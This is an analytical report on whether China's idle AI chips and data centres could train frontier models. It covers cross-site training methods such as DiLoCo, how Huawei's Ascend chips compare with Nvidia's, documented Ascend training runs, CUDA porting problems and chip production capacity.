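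Assembling a useful set of cards would be harder. Someone collecting them from ten sites would want the same model from each, because the slowest cards limit the speed of the whole set and different makers' cards need different software. A collection of 10,000 mixed cards might include only a few thousand that work well together.

The owners may not want to give up their cards either. A city that borrowed money to build a computing centre would be left with the debt and an empty building. Some local governments have tried to rent their idle cards to cloud companies, which would manage them better. But the cards would stay where they are, so this helps inference more than it helps a large training run.

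Moving chips makes most sense when the destination is already suitable. The western park with the mostly empty hall for 100,000 Chinese cards could be suitable, if the hall has the power, cooling and network its design calls for. Moving idle Ascend cards there would put both the cards and the hall to use, without a wait for new chips. Moving them would probably be quicker than refitting ten small centres, and only the receiving site would need expert staff.

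### What an empty hall saves

ChinaTalk puts the cost of building a data centre in China at about $6 million per megawatt, so a new 20-megawatt building would cost $120 million. With Huawei's chips, this is a little over a third of the combined cost of the building and hardware:

120 / (120 + 208) ≈ 37%

With H200s and their network, it is much less:

120 / (120 + 690) ≈ 15%

Reusing a finished hall with the right power and cooling could save 15% to 37% of the initial cost. Reusing an old hall that needs a thorough refit would save much less. According to Huawei, civil works make up about 10% of the cost of an AI data centre, excluding servers. If only the structure is reusable, the owner would save about $12 million, or 1.5% to 4% of the initial cost.

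Delays can quickly cancel out even the larger saving. ChinaTalk assumes the chips have a working life of three years, so $690 million of H200s and network equipment would lose about $19 million in value a month. Over a six-month wait for a refit, they would lose almost as much as a new building costs. Huawei's chips cost less for the same power, so they would lose about $6 million a month and take nearly two years to lose $120 million. An owner could avoid this loss by refitting the hall before the chips arrive, but an owner who is still waiting for chips may also have time to build a new hall.

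An idle site's most valuable asset may be its right to use electricity. Range says energy quotas and power supplies are extremely scarce in and around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. A company that can't get a new quota there might buy an old data centre for its grid connection and replace almost everything inside. Power is easier to get in western China, so a company with 10,000 good chips has less reason to accept an unsuitable building there.

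## Whether chips at scattered sites can train one model

A developer who can't gather enough good chips in one building could leave them where they are and connect the buildings. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* Doing this with China's idle chips would be harder. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (周, 孙 and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories and a partner institute, describes the country's advanced AI chips as "few, mixed and scattered".

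### What the chips have to exchange

Engineers can divide a training job between chips in several ways, and each produces different traffic between them. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic of a single layer of the model. They exchange results many times in every step. These exchanges must take only microseconds, so the chips have to be in the same server or very close together. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds some of the layers and passes its results to the group that holds the next layers. In data parallelism, each group has a copy of the whole model and processes different text. The groups average the parameter changes they calculate after every step.

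周 and colleagues estimate that in a cluster of a thousand cards, data parallelism needs links of hundreds of gigabits a second, while pipeline parallelism needs only tens. *CrossPipe* (2025) also finds pipeline parallelism the most feasible way to train across data centres. However, each group of cards in a pipeline has to wait for the previous group's results, and distance lengthens the wait.

Distance matters less to data parallelism, since a signal in optical fibre covers 1,000 kilometres in about 5 milliseconds. The problem is the amount of data. Suppose that two sites train a model with a trillion parameters, and that each parameter's update takes two bytes. Each site must send the other 2 terabytes, which on a link of 100 gigabits a second takes:

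2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits / (100 × 10⁹ bits a second) = 160 seconds

If each training step takes 10 seconds and each exchange of updates takes 160, chips that exchange updates after every step compute for only 6% of the time. If they exchange updates after every 100 steps, they compute for 1,000 seconds and wait for 160, so training takes 16% longer than it would with no waiting. They lose even less time if they send the data while they compute the next steps.

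A faster link would also help. Epoch AI estimated what it would take to train a 72-trillion-parameter model at 23 American sites on a 4,800-kilometre network, with the sites exchanging updates after every training step. The links would have to carry 6 million gigabits a second, 60,000 times as much as the link described above. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the price of the data centres, and training would take at most 5% longer.

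Those calculations depend on the size of the 23 sites, the smallest of which has 300 megawatts of power. At Epoch AI's American price of $53,000 a kilometre, laying a new 500-kilometre cable would cost $26.5 million. A thousand Huawei chips cost about $21 million at ChinaTalk's price for the CloudMatrix, so the cable to a typical small Chinese centre could cost more than the centre's chips. Such a centre would have to use existing fibre.

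### Chinese tests on fast links

China Telecom has shown that existing fibre can link separate sites well enough to train one model. It first trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs (the type of AI chip Nvidia makes) over 120 kilometres of installed fibre, at more than 95% of single-site speed, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes the Industry's First 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster*. It then trained a 177-billion-parameter model on the same number of GPUs over 500 kilometres, at 97% to 99% of single-site speed, according to the company's announcement in Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*.

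The link in the longer test carried 3,200 gigabits a second. At two bytes per parameter, a full update of the 177-billion-parameter model would cross it in about 0.9 seconds, so the small loss of speed is believable. The fibre ran in a loop between the neighbouring cities of Beijing and Tianjin, and one operator managed the whole system. Ten times as many chips would finish each step sooner, so they would need a link up to ten times as fast.

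In *GeoPipe*, Zhang (2025) connected data centres with Huawei's Ascend chips over an optical network and arranged the pipeline so that chips could compute while data was on its way. This cut the share of time that chips spent waiting by up to 79%. A cut of that size would reduce waiting from 20% of the time to about 4%.

Lei, Xu and Li (2026) describe their system in *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* as the first of its kind in production, and China Telecom calls its own the first commercial pilot. 周 and colleagues complain that Chinese groups announce many such tests but disclose few details. They note that engineers set up almost all the tests by hand, and that none had yet combined computing centres with different owners.

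### The claim of 98% over 2,000 kilometres

The best-known Chinese claim is that the Future Network Test Facility, also called CENI, works as a computing pool 2,000 kilometres wide with 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. The facility opened in December 2025 and links 40 cities with 55,000 kilometres of fibre. Liu Yunjie, the project's director, gave the 98% figure to the state-run Science and Technology Daily (Gizmodo, 2025).

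In the experiment that the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) describes in its account of the facility's official acceptance, the network transferred 72 terabytes of data from a radio telescope in Guizhou to a university in Hubei in 1.6 hours. Tom's Hardware calculates that this is close to 100 gigabits a second over about 1,000 kilometres. Liu has also said that the network loses no data and that delays vary by less than 20 microseconds, according to All About Industries' *Super-fast computer network China tests CENI, its new data highway*. Both are good results for a network, but neither measures how well chips at separate sites can train a model together.

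Liu gave one figure for training, which Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* repeats from the South China Morning Post. Liu said that each training step for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes about 16 seconds on the network and would take more than 20 seconds longer without it. This compares the new network with a worse one, so it doesn't show how close training on the network comes to the speed of a single data centre.

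If the 98% is also correct, distance adds only about 0.3 seconds to each 16-second step. A link of 100 gigabits a second carries 4 gigabytes in that time, but a full update of even a 100-billion-parameter model is 200 gigabytes. Liu's team would have had to use a much faster link, divide the model by layers or send most of the data during computation. All three are possible, and China Telecom's link was 32 times as fast as a 100-gigabit one. The 98% is therefore plausible, but it is weaker evidence than China Telecom's result, which comes with a model, a number of chips and a link speed.

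### Exchanging less often

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is a method that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023 for training over slow links. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy separately, for example for 100 steps.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones to find how far each has moved.
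4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. Each site applies the average to the old copy, along with some of the movement from earlier rounds, which is called momentum. All sites now have the same model again and begin the next round.

With M sites, the average in step 4 is:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_site)

where θ stands for the parameters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo's inventors could wait for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

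The loss grows with the number of sites, because the separate copies of the model become more different from each other. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight is equivalent to dividing the computing power by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, using 100 sites would divide it by about 2.5, leaving the equivalent of 40 sites' worth of chips in one place. This is a guess from small experiments, but it suggests a few large sites are much better than many small ones.

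Each site also has to hold the whole model. A trillion-parameter model's checkpoint is 14 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 175 H100s before training began. A centre with 100 cards could take part only by splitting the model with other centres.

Later methods reduce the amount of data. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while the sites go on training, and rounds each number to 4 bits. SparseLoCo sends only the most important changes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used it to pick the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, with 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 for its position. Compared with sending all of them in 32 bits, this reduces the data by a factor of:

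4,096 × 32 / (64 × (2 + 12)) ≈ 146

Each site keeps a record of what it left out and adds it to later rounds. With the same compression, the trillion-parameter update would shrink to about 27 gigabytes and take 2 seconds to send at 100 gigabits a second, or less than four minutes at 1 gigabit a second. A link as fast as CENI has demonstrated would then be ample, if the method still works on a model 14 times the size of Lidin and colleagues'.

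*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of DiLoCo in which sites don't wait for one another. Each site keeps training while it sends pieces of its model to a central program, which waits briefly, then merges the pieces that have arrived, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that breaks down misses some rounds and collects the current model when it returns. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, chips did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could also continue on fewer chips when some failed.

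Decoupled DiLoCo could also use some chips that are free only part of the time, which ordinary training cannot easily do. Douillard and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on four permanent groups of chips, with up to 12 more groups joining and leaving in a simulated day-night cycle. With the extra groups, training took 38% less time and the model scored about as well.

### The largest runs so far

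| Run | Parameters | Chips and links | Efficiency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14 groups of 8 H100s, over the internet | Computing 82% of the time | Similar to a central run with as much computing power |
| DiLoCoX, 2025 | 107 billion | 160 A800s, network slowed to 1 gigabit a second | 357 times as fast as ordinary training on the same network | Clearly worse than ordinary training |
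| China Telecom's 500 km test | 177 billion | 1,024 GPUs, 3,200 gigabits a second | 97–99% of single-site speed | No loss expected, as updates are not delayed or compressed |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 groups of 8 B200s, over the internet | Computing 94.5% of the time | Close to Llama 2 70B |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 12 billion | Four US regions, 2–5 gigabits a second | Over 20 times as fast as ordinary training on such links | Equal in tests on models of up to 9 billion |

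*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports the 12-billion-parameter run. Gemma models trained with the method scored 64.1% on average, against 64.4% with ordinary training. This is the most careful comparison of quality, because the same team trained both versions.

The comparison for Covenant-72B is looser. The model beat Meta's Llama 2 70B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 67.1% to 65.6%, and lost on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by 80.6% to 84.3%. Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as much text, but it dates from 2023, and improvements in training data since then may have hidden some of the performance lost by training across scattered sites. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled. Another internet-trained model, the 40-billion-parameter Consilience, scored 24.2% on MMLU, about the same as random guessing.

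*DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) matters most to the Chinese debate because it comes from a China Mobile subsidiary, but its results are weak. The team used software to slow the network between their servers, so they did not test real distance. They call the loss of quality negligible, but after 4,000 steps the model's error was 4.20, against 3.90 with ordinary training. On the usual logarithmic scale, that means the model typically gave the correct next token about 26% less probability than the ordinarily trained one did.

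The speedup of 357 times is also less impressive than it looks, since ordinary training had almost stopped on such a slow network. Qi and colleagues' system processed 3,728 tokens a second. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and an A800 has the same rated speed as an A100, so the model FLOP utilisation was roughly:

6 × 107 × 10⁹ × 3,728 / (160 × 312 × 10¹²) ≈ 5%

CAICT regards 40% to 50% as good. At Qi and colleagues' training speed, processing the 1.1 trillion tokens used to train Covenant-72B would take more than nine years.

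None of the runs over slow links came close to frontier scale. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet-based runs used about a thousandth of the computation used to train leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. By the same rule of six operations per parameter per token, Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, which is also about a thousandth of what those models used. It ran on 160 chips at a time, fewer than in a single Chinese centre of 1,000 cards.

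Epoch AI nevertheless expects the methods to work at frontier scale, but doubts that the volunteers and small companies behind these networks can gather enough chips this decade. The Chinese government might find that easier, because its idle chips are already in data centres and local authorities own many of them. Training across many sites would still lower the model's quality. 周 and colleagues expect developers of the largest models to use at most three sites, preferably in one city and with the same type of chip.

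### Mixed chips

Chips from different makers need different software even to exchange data. *H2* (2025) presents a system that gives them a common programming interface and communication library, then divides the model's layers between them according to their speed and memory. The system was used to train a 100-billion-parameter model on more than 1,000 chips of several types. The paper reports a "superlinear speedup", which would mean the mixed cluster did more work than its parts could do separately. This could happen if, for example, chips with plenty of memory take the layers that need it most.

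The Shanghai AI Laboratory, China Telecom and China Unicom have trained a model on different types of chips at sites 1,500 kilometres apart, according to 周 and colleagues. Methods like DiLoCo make it easier to mix chips, because each site can use one type of chip and its own software. The sites only have to exchange parameters in the same format.

Differences in chip speed can still disrupt training. ChinaTalk warns that a model may stop improving altogether if updates arrive late or out of step. Douillard and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they combined two generations of Google's chips, with the slowest running 18% behind the fastest. When the central program merged updates as soon as any site sent one, the model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6% to 25.7%. Waiting briefly for updates from more sites brought the score back to 37.0% without leaving any chips idle.

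China's chips differ in speed by much more than 18%. An Ascend 910C, for example, has about 2.4 times the rated speed of an A100. A developer could make up for this by giving the slower site more chips or less text to process, but this takes more work as the number of chip types and sites grows.

### Work that tolerates distance

Much of the work of building a modern model doesn't require this constant exchange. For example, developers use existing models to generate synthetic data, which is text for training later models. Each copy of a model can generate text on its own and send back only that text.

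Reinforcement learning is also easy to split across sites. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The attempts are independent of one another, so different sites can run them. The training site has to send out new parameters after each update, but Epoch AI reports that the other sites can often use a version two to five updates old, so they can keep working while the new one is on its way. INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project by the company Prime Intellect, used more than 800 machines around the world in this way to train a 32-billion-parameter model. The attempts took four times as much computing power as updating the parameters.

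*StreamRL* (2025) tested this division with two types of chip that Chinese companies own. H20s in one data centre produced the trial runs for a 7-billion-parameter model, and H800s in another trained it. For the same hardware cost, this setup did 23% to 31% more work than a single data centre. Even for a 72-billion-parameter model, sending the new parameters over an 80-gigabit-a-second link took less than 2% of the time. *TensorHub* (2026) cuts the delay further. It sends the parameters between data centres once and copies them to the other chips over the local network, so two chips wait 2.5 seconds instead of every chip waiting 7.8 seconds.

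*基于广域分布式推理网络的PD分离架构与实现* (王, 邓 and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a China Telecom inference network that would spread even the two stages of a single answer, reading the request and writing the reply, over a wide area.

### Using idle chips to free better ones

Idle chips could therefore help to train a frontier model without joining the training cluster. They would run inference, generate synthetic data and carry out trial runs, while the developer used its best chips for training. Trial runs took 80% of the computing power in INTELLECT-2, so moving them elsewhere in a similar project would free most of the chips the developer would otherwise need for reinforcement learning.

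Inference is an even larger pool. By ChinaTalk's estimate, it needs more than three times as much hardware as training, which takes 128,000 H100-equivalents. The 100,000 cards in CAICT's survey that better management might at most bring into use equal about 31,000 H100s. If all of them took over work from better chips, the capacity available for training could grow by about a quarter:

31,000 / 128,000 ≈ 24%

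The surveyed cards could not contribute much more than this. Many of the chips now used for inference are H20s, which would add little to training if freed. Freeing chips would help significantly only if they are fast and a developer has them in a large cluster already or can move them into one.

Running copies of a model requires much less of the idle chips than pretraining does. A trillion-parameter model with one byte per parameter fits in the memory of 13 H100s, so even a centre with 100 cards could run several copies. Engineers would still have to adapt the model to each type of chip. Centres can also use quiet hours to generate synthetic data and do trial runs, and if they are interrupted, they lose only the unfinished attempt.

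Trust may be a bigger obstacle than technology. To use a local government's centre, a developer would have to send it a copy of an unreleased model. 周 and colleagues say that companies are already reluctant to rent public cloud computing, partly because they don't trust it with their data. Lidin and colleagues partly solved the problem of trusting work from strangers by testing whether each participant's update improved the model. That test doesn't stop a participant from copying the model.

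ByteDance and Tencent planned to divide work in this way between their own Huawei and Nvidia chips. Sending work to other owners' idle chips seems harder. DeepSeek publishes many of its models, so secrecy should matter less to it than to most developers, yet it was still rationing access to its chatbot in November 2026.

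## Whether Chinese AI chips can train frontier models

Caijing found in 2024 that many of China's least-used clusters run on Chinese chips. If those chips can only run finished models, they can help a frontier developer only by freeing better chips for training. If they can also train models, Huang may be right that a country with cheap power can make up for weak chips by using more of them.

### How the chips compare

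Huawei's main AI chips are the Ascend 910B, the 910C and the 950. The 950 went into mass production in early 2026, and the 950DT, a version with faster memory, was due at the end of the year. This table compares them with three Nvidia chips. The Ascend, H100 and B200 figures come from Epoch AI and from Blablová and Rahman, and the H20 figures are Nvidia's own ratings. Link speeds count traffic in both directions.

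| Chip | Arithmetic (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | Links to other chips, terabytes a second | Power, watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 0.38 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 400 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 700 |
| Ascend 950DT | About 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | – |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 400 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 700 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2.3 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 1,000 |

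Huawei's newest chip, the 950DT, is slower at arithmetic than the 910C, which it replaces. Many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from TSMC, whereas Huawei depends much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC for the 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the pieces of silicon smaller to get more working chips, because larger pieces are more likely to contain a defect. But the 950DT has faster memory and faster links between chips than the 910C.

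Arithmetic speed limits how much a chip can do, but in training the chip often has to wait for its memory. ChinaTalk assumes that a large training job performs about 200 operations for every byte it reads from memory. A chip can then work no faster than its memory bandwidth times 200. For the 910C and the H100, that gives:

3.2 × 10¹² × 200 = 640 trillion operations a second

3.3 × 10¹² × 200 = 660 trillion operations a second

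By this estimate, the two chips are almost equally fast in training, because the H100 can use only about two-thirds of its rated speed. The B200 reaches 1,600 trillion operations per second. The H20 has plenty of memory bandwidth but can't exceed its rated 148 trillion.

DeepSeek's tests were less favourable to Huawei, with the 910C reaching about 60% of an H100's performance, according to Blablová and Rahman. ChinaTalk ranks the 910C lower still, slightly below the H20 for training. That seems too low, because even at 30% of its rated speed, a 910C would perform about 226 trillion operations a second, about 50% more than the H20's maximum.

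Links between chips matter most for mixture-of-experts models, which many Chinese developers now use. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. This reduces computation, but the experts are spread over many chips, so tokens have to travel between chips at each layer, and chips with slow links sit idle for much of the time.

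### What Huawei's linked systems recover

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them at high speed. In its CloudMatrix 384, every chip can send 400 gigabytes a second to the others without congestion. In Nvidia's NVL72, each Blackwell chip sends 900 gigabytes a second within its group of 72, but only 100 to chips outside it. Huawei's system may therefore be better connected for a job that needs constant exchange among 200 chips, even though its links are slower than those within an NVL72.

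The price of this is electricity. By ChinaTalk's method, one CloudMatrix does about twice as much training as one NVL72, but it draws about 600 kilowatts, against 145. ChinaTalk also compares two 400-megawatt data centres:

| | CloudMatrix 384 in China | Blackwell NVL72 in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 520 | 2,154 |
| Cost of the systems | $4.2 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Usable training speed | 128,000 PFLOPS | 248,000 PFLOPS |

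For the same amount of training, the Chinese site uses almost twice as much power, and its hardware costs about 44% more. Industrial electricity costs about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in China and 9 cents in the United States, so the Chinese power bill would be only about 30% higher. Electricity is also a small part of a data centre's total cost, so Huang is largely right that China can afford to power inefficient chips.

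Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due at the end of 2026 and joins up to 8,192 chips. On paper, it has the computing power of about 4,100 H100s, or half that of the cluster that trained GPT-4. But Huawei can't give every chip a fast path to every other at this size. It puts 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system, and traffic between distant chips has to share links. Huawei advertises a terabyte a second in each direction, but that is how fast a chip can send data into the network, and a distant chip may receive it much more slowly. Epoch AI points out that Huawei doesn't publish measurements of how well the whole system works.

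Huang suggested using four or ten times as many chips. That would roughly cover today's gap, since Nvidia's B300 is about seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 with 4-bit numbers. But Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, when even ten Ascends would not match one new Nvidia chip. Huawei also makes fewer chips than Nvidia, so it isn't currently making up for slower chips by producing more of them.

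### Models trained on Ascend chips

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (Huawei's Pangu Team, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a large training run on Chinese chips. The team trained a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips and reached a model FLOP utilisation of 30.0%, up from an initial 18.9% on about 4,000 chips. Training speed rose from 0.61 million to 1.46 million tokens a second, an increase of about 60% per chip.

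The team got part of this improvement by designing the model for the chip. It simulated about 10,000 designs on the Ascend 910B and chose one with fewer, wider layers, which ran faster in both training and inference. It then changed the software to separate traffic within a server from the slower traffic between servers, and to send data while the chips were computing. Some experts receive far more tokens than others, so the software predicted which would be busiest and rearranged them to even out the load.

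The result still falls short of the 40% to 50% that CAICT considers good. At the 910B's rated speed, the 6,000 chips did about as much work as this many H100s running at 40%:

6,000 × 0.38 × (0.30 / 0.40) ≈ 1,700

This may be a little unfair to Huawei, because mixtures of experts are hard to run efficiently on any hardware. A later paper, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), reports that refining the same techniques raised utilisation by about a third on a smaller model.

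The Pangu Team says its model performs about as well as DeepSeek R1, which came out in early 2025. The run used a modest, older chip of the kind Huawei was selling during the building boom, so idle 910Bs aren't necessarily useless for training. But training such a model requires several thousand of them on a fast network, and engineers as good as Huawei's.

China Telecom has trained an even larger model on Ascends. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of models that the company built with Huawei, the largest of which has 1.1 trillion parameters and was trained on 8,192 Ascends. The report says that training speed rose almost in proportion to the number of chips. This is encouraging because ChinaTalk's main objection to using large numbers of weak chips is that they end up waiting for one another, which apparently had not yet happened at about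 8,000 chips.

Other developers have used Chinese chips. In January 2024, the speech-technology company iFlytek released Spark 3.5, reportedly the first large language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware. It released a reasoning model, Spark X1, a year later, according to Blablová and Rahman. In *SLAI T-Rex-V2*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used one of Huawei's large linked systems for reinforcement learning and other late stages of training. Alibaba is using its own chips to train its next Qwen model.

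All the Ascend runs with published chip counts are small by frontier standards. Blablová and Rahman noted in 2025 that Huawei had disclosed runs on only several thousand chips, while frontier developers used hundreds of thousands. China Telecom's run on 8,192 chips is also far below that scale.

### DeepSeek's failed attempt

In the best-known failure, DeepSeek reportedly tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI. At around the same time, social media posts claimed that DeepSeek had trained R2 on the Ascend 910B, a claim that Blablová and Rahman described as unconfirmed.

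Huawei's engineers could train Pangu on Ascends but could not do the same for DeepSeek. One likely reason is that Huawei designed Pangu for the Ascend, while DeepSeek had designed its models and software for Nvidia's chips. The developer Zhipu noticed an example of this when it borrowed from DeepSeek's V3 model. Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University (2026) say in *GLM-5* that DeepSeek chose the number of V3's attention heads, the parts that relate tokens to one another, to suit Nvidia's H800, and that the same number is a poor choice for other hardware.

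If this explanation is right, DeepSeek failed more because switching from Nvidia's chips is hard than because of the Ascend's limits. The difficulty of switching is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to use idle Ascends. Like DeepSeek, most leading Chinese developers have built their models around Nvidia's chips for years, and they would have to redesign them or accept poor performance.

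### Moving software from CUDA

Most AI developers write their programs in PyTorch, a general framework that passes each operation to CUDA when running on an Nvidia chip. On an Ascend, an adapter translates the operations for CANN instead, and a Huawei library handles communication between chips. In principle, a simple program needs few changes to run on an Ascend.

Leading developers, though, write special routines to get more speed out of a particular chip, and they have to rewrite these for a different chip. To run GLM-5 on Ascends, for example, Zhipu wrote new routines for selecting which earlier tokens the model considers. One of them combined 13 small operations into one.

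A program can also run without errors and still train the model incorrectly. Liu and colleagues describe a project on thousands of chips in which two hardware platforms gave clearly different results before the main run began. To find such a fault, they start with a tiny model on one chip, check that both platforms give the same answers, and add chips and parameters until the difference returns. The model's first predictions matched, but the parameter changes that followed did not, because the software applied weight decay, a routine correction that shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, differently on the two platforms.

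The fix was small, but finding the fault took engineers who could compare the intermediate numbers on both systems. Many local-government centres would struggle to do this. If nobody noticed it, a developer could use months of computing time training a bad model.

Software problems have eased most for inference. When Zhipu published GLM-5 in February 2026, the model already ran on chips from seven Chinese makers. But *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascends, found that the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, has only some of the Nvidia version's features, and that the set changes from release to release.

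Training software has also improved. Liu and colleagues built a tool that decides in hours how to divide a model across Ascend chips, a task that had taken experts days. Epoch AI still considers CANN years behind CUDA. It expects CANN to improve faster as more Chinese developers use it and report its faults, and US export controls are pushing them to use it.

### What the strongest models of 2026 ran on

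The best evidence for training on Chinese chips comes from Huawei's Pangu models and a state telecoms company's TeleChat models. Zhipu included neither among the rivals it compared with GLM-5. The evidence is much less clear for the models that do compete with the best American ones.

In Zhipu's tests, GLM-5 performed about as well on average as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Zhipu says it adapted the model to Chinese chips "from the first day", but the chapter on those chips in the paper *GLM-5* is about running the finished model, not training it. The paper also describes trying out CUDA routines for reinforcement learning, so at least some of the reinforcement learning work probably took place on Nvidia hardware.

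The Beijing company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Days later, Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The word "likely" suggests that he was more certain that Moonshot had the chips than of what it did with them. The United States bars the sale of Blackwell-generation chips, including the GB300, to Chinese companies. Chiacu, reporting for Reuters, writes that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which means training K3 on Fable's answers.

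Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment at the time, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Schwartz reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that the US Commerce Department is formally investigating whether companies like Moonshot are gaining access to advanced American chips. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, had said earlier in the year that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on efficiency, Fortune (2026) reports. Her statement is compatible with the accusation, since a company can be short of chips and still have some advanced ones.

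A second claim emerged in November. According to loan documents obtained by Bloomberg and described in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). The servers' owner, whose website describes it as a drone distributor, had bought them from a firm that mainly sells alcohol. Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it has no business relationship with the owner and did not take part in or approve the financing.

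If this deal existed, Moonshot signed it after releasing K3, so those servers can't have trained that model. If each held eight chips, they would also equal only about 650 H100s. Bloomberg estimates that the price was about four and a half times the American rate. If the documents are accurate, a leading developer paid that premium for banned Nvidia chips in Qingyang, a city with plenty of spare capacity.

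虎嗅网 calls Chinese developers' use of advanced chips abroad an open secret. It explains that pre-training requires very stable chips and Chinese ones are still catching up. This broadly supports part of Kratsios's accusation but doesn't show which chips trained K3.

| Model | Training hardware | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 2025 | About 6,000 Ascends | Documented by Huawei |
| TeleChat3-MoE, 2025 | Up to 8,192 Ascends | Documented by China Telecom and Huawei |
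| Spark 3.5 and X1, 2024–25 | Chinese chips | Reported |
| DeepSeek R2 | Ascends at first, then Nvidia | Reported |
| GLM-5, 2026 | Probably some Nvidia chips | Inferred from Zhipu's technical account |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | Nvidia GB300s | Alleged by a US official |

### Feasibility, cost and speed

Chinese chips can train very large models, since they have already trained one with more than a trillion parameters. They could probably also train a model like GLM-5. Zhipu used 28.5 trillion tokens for its base model, which has 744 billion parameters, about the same as Pangu Ultra MoE. At Pangu's training speed, 6,000 Ascends would need:

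28.5 × 10¹² / (1.46 × 10⁶) ≈ 19.5 million seconds, or about 226 days

A developer could shorten the seven-and-a-half-month wait by using more chips. At the same speed per chip, China Telecom's cluster would take about five and a half months.

GLM-5 is a modest target in terms of computing power, however. Each token uses only 40 billion of its parameters, so the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives:

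6 × 40 × 10⁹ × 28.5 × 10¹² ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations

Training a model like Grok 4 took about 70 times as many. The Ascend's specifications don't rule out a run of that size, but no documented run comes close. A cluster of 100,000 chips would break down far more often than one of 8,000 and have much more traffic between distant chips, so good results on the smaller cluster are only weak evidence about the larger one.

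Costs also depend heavily on how well the software works. ChinaTalk compares two 400-megawatt sites and estimates that the American one would train about twice as fast, assuming that only memory slows the chips down. If the Chinese CloudMatrix site instead achieved Pangu's 30% utilisation and the American Blackwell site achieved 40%, the American site would train about three times as fast. A Chinese developer could match it with three sites of the same size, if it could get the nearly 600,000 Ascend 910Cs needed to fill them.

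## Whether China has spare capacity to make AI chips

Nearly 600,000 Ascend 910Cs would be most of a year's output for Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that the company made 800,000 Ascends of all kinds in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. If every chip drew as much power as one in a CloudMatrix 384, the 2026 output would need:

1.5 million × 600 kW / 384 ≈ 2.3 gigawatts

Everlyn and colleagues counted about 20 gigawatts of Chinese data centres under way, almost nine times as much. Not all of that is for AI, and builders will need several years to finish it, but China clearly has enough data-centre space for its chips. To fill more of that space, China would need to import chips, or Huawei would need to make more than it does now. Huang says China's chip factories have spare capacity.

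### Factories for older chips

Chipmakers label their processes in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number generally means more transistors in the same area. China makes huge numbers of chips at 28 nm and above for cars, appliances and power supplies. The factories that make them can't produce a competitive AI processor, because the same circuits would need several times as much silicon as at 7 nm and use far more electricity. Even at 7 nm, the 910C needs two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and Epoch AI puts the largest piece a factory can print at about 850 square millimetres.

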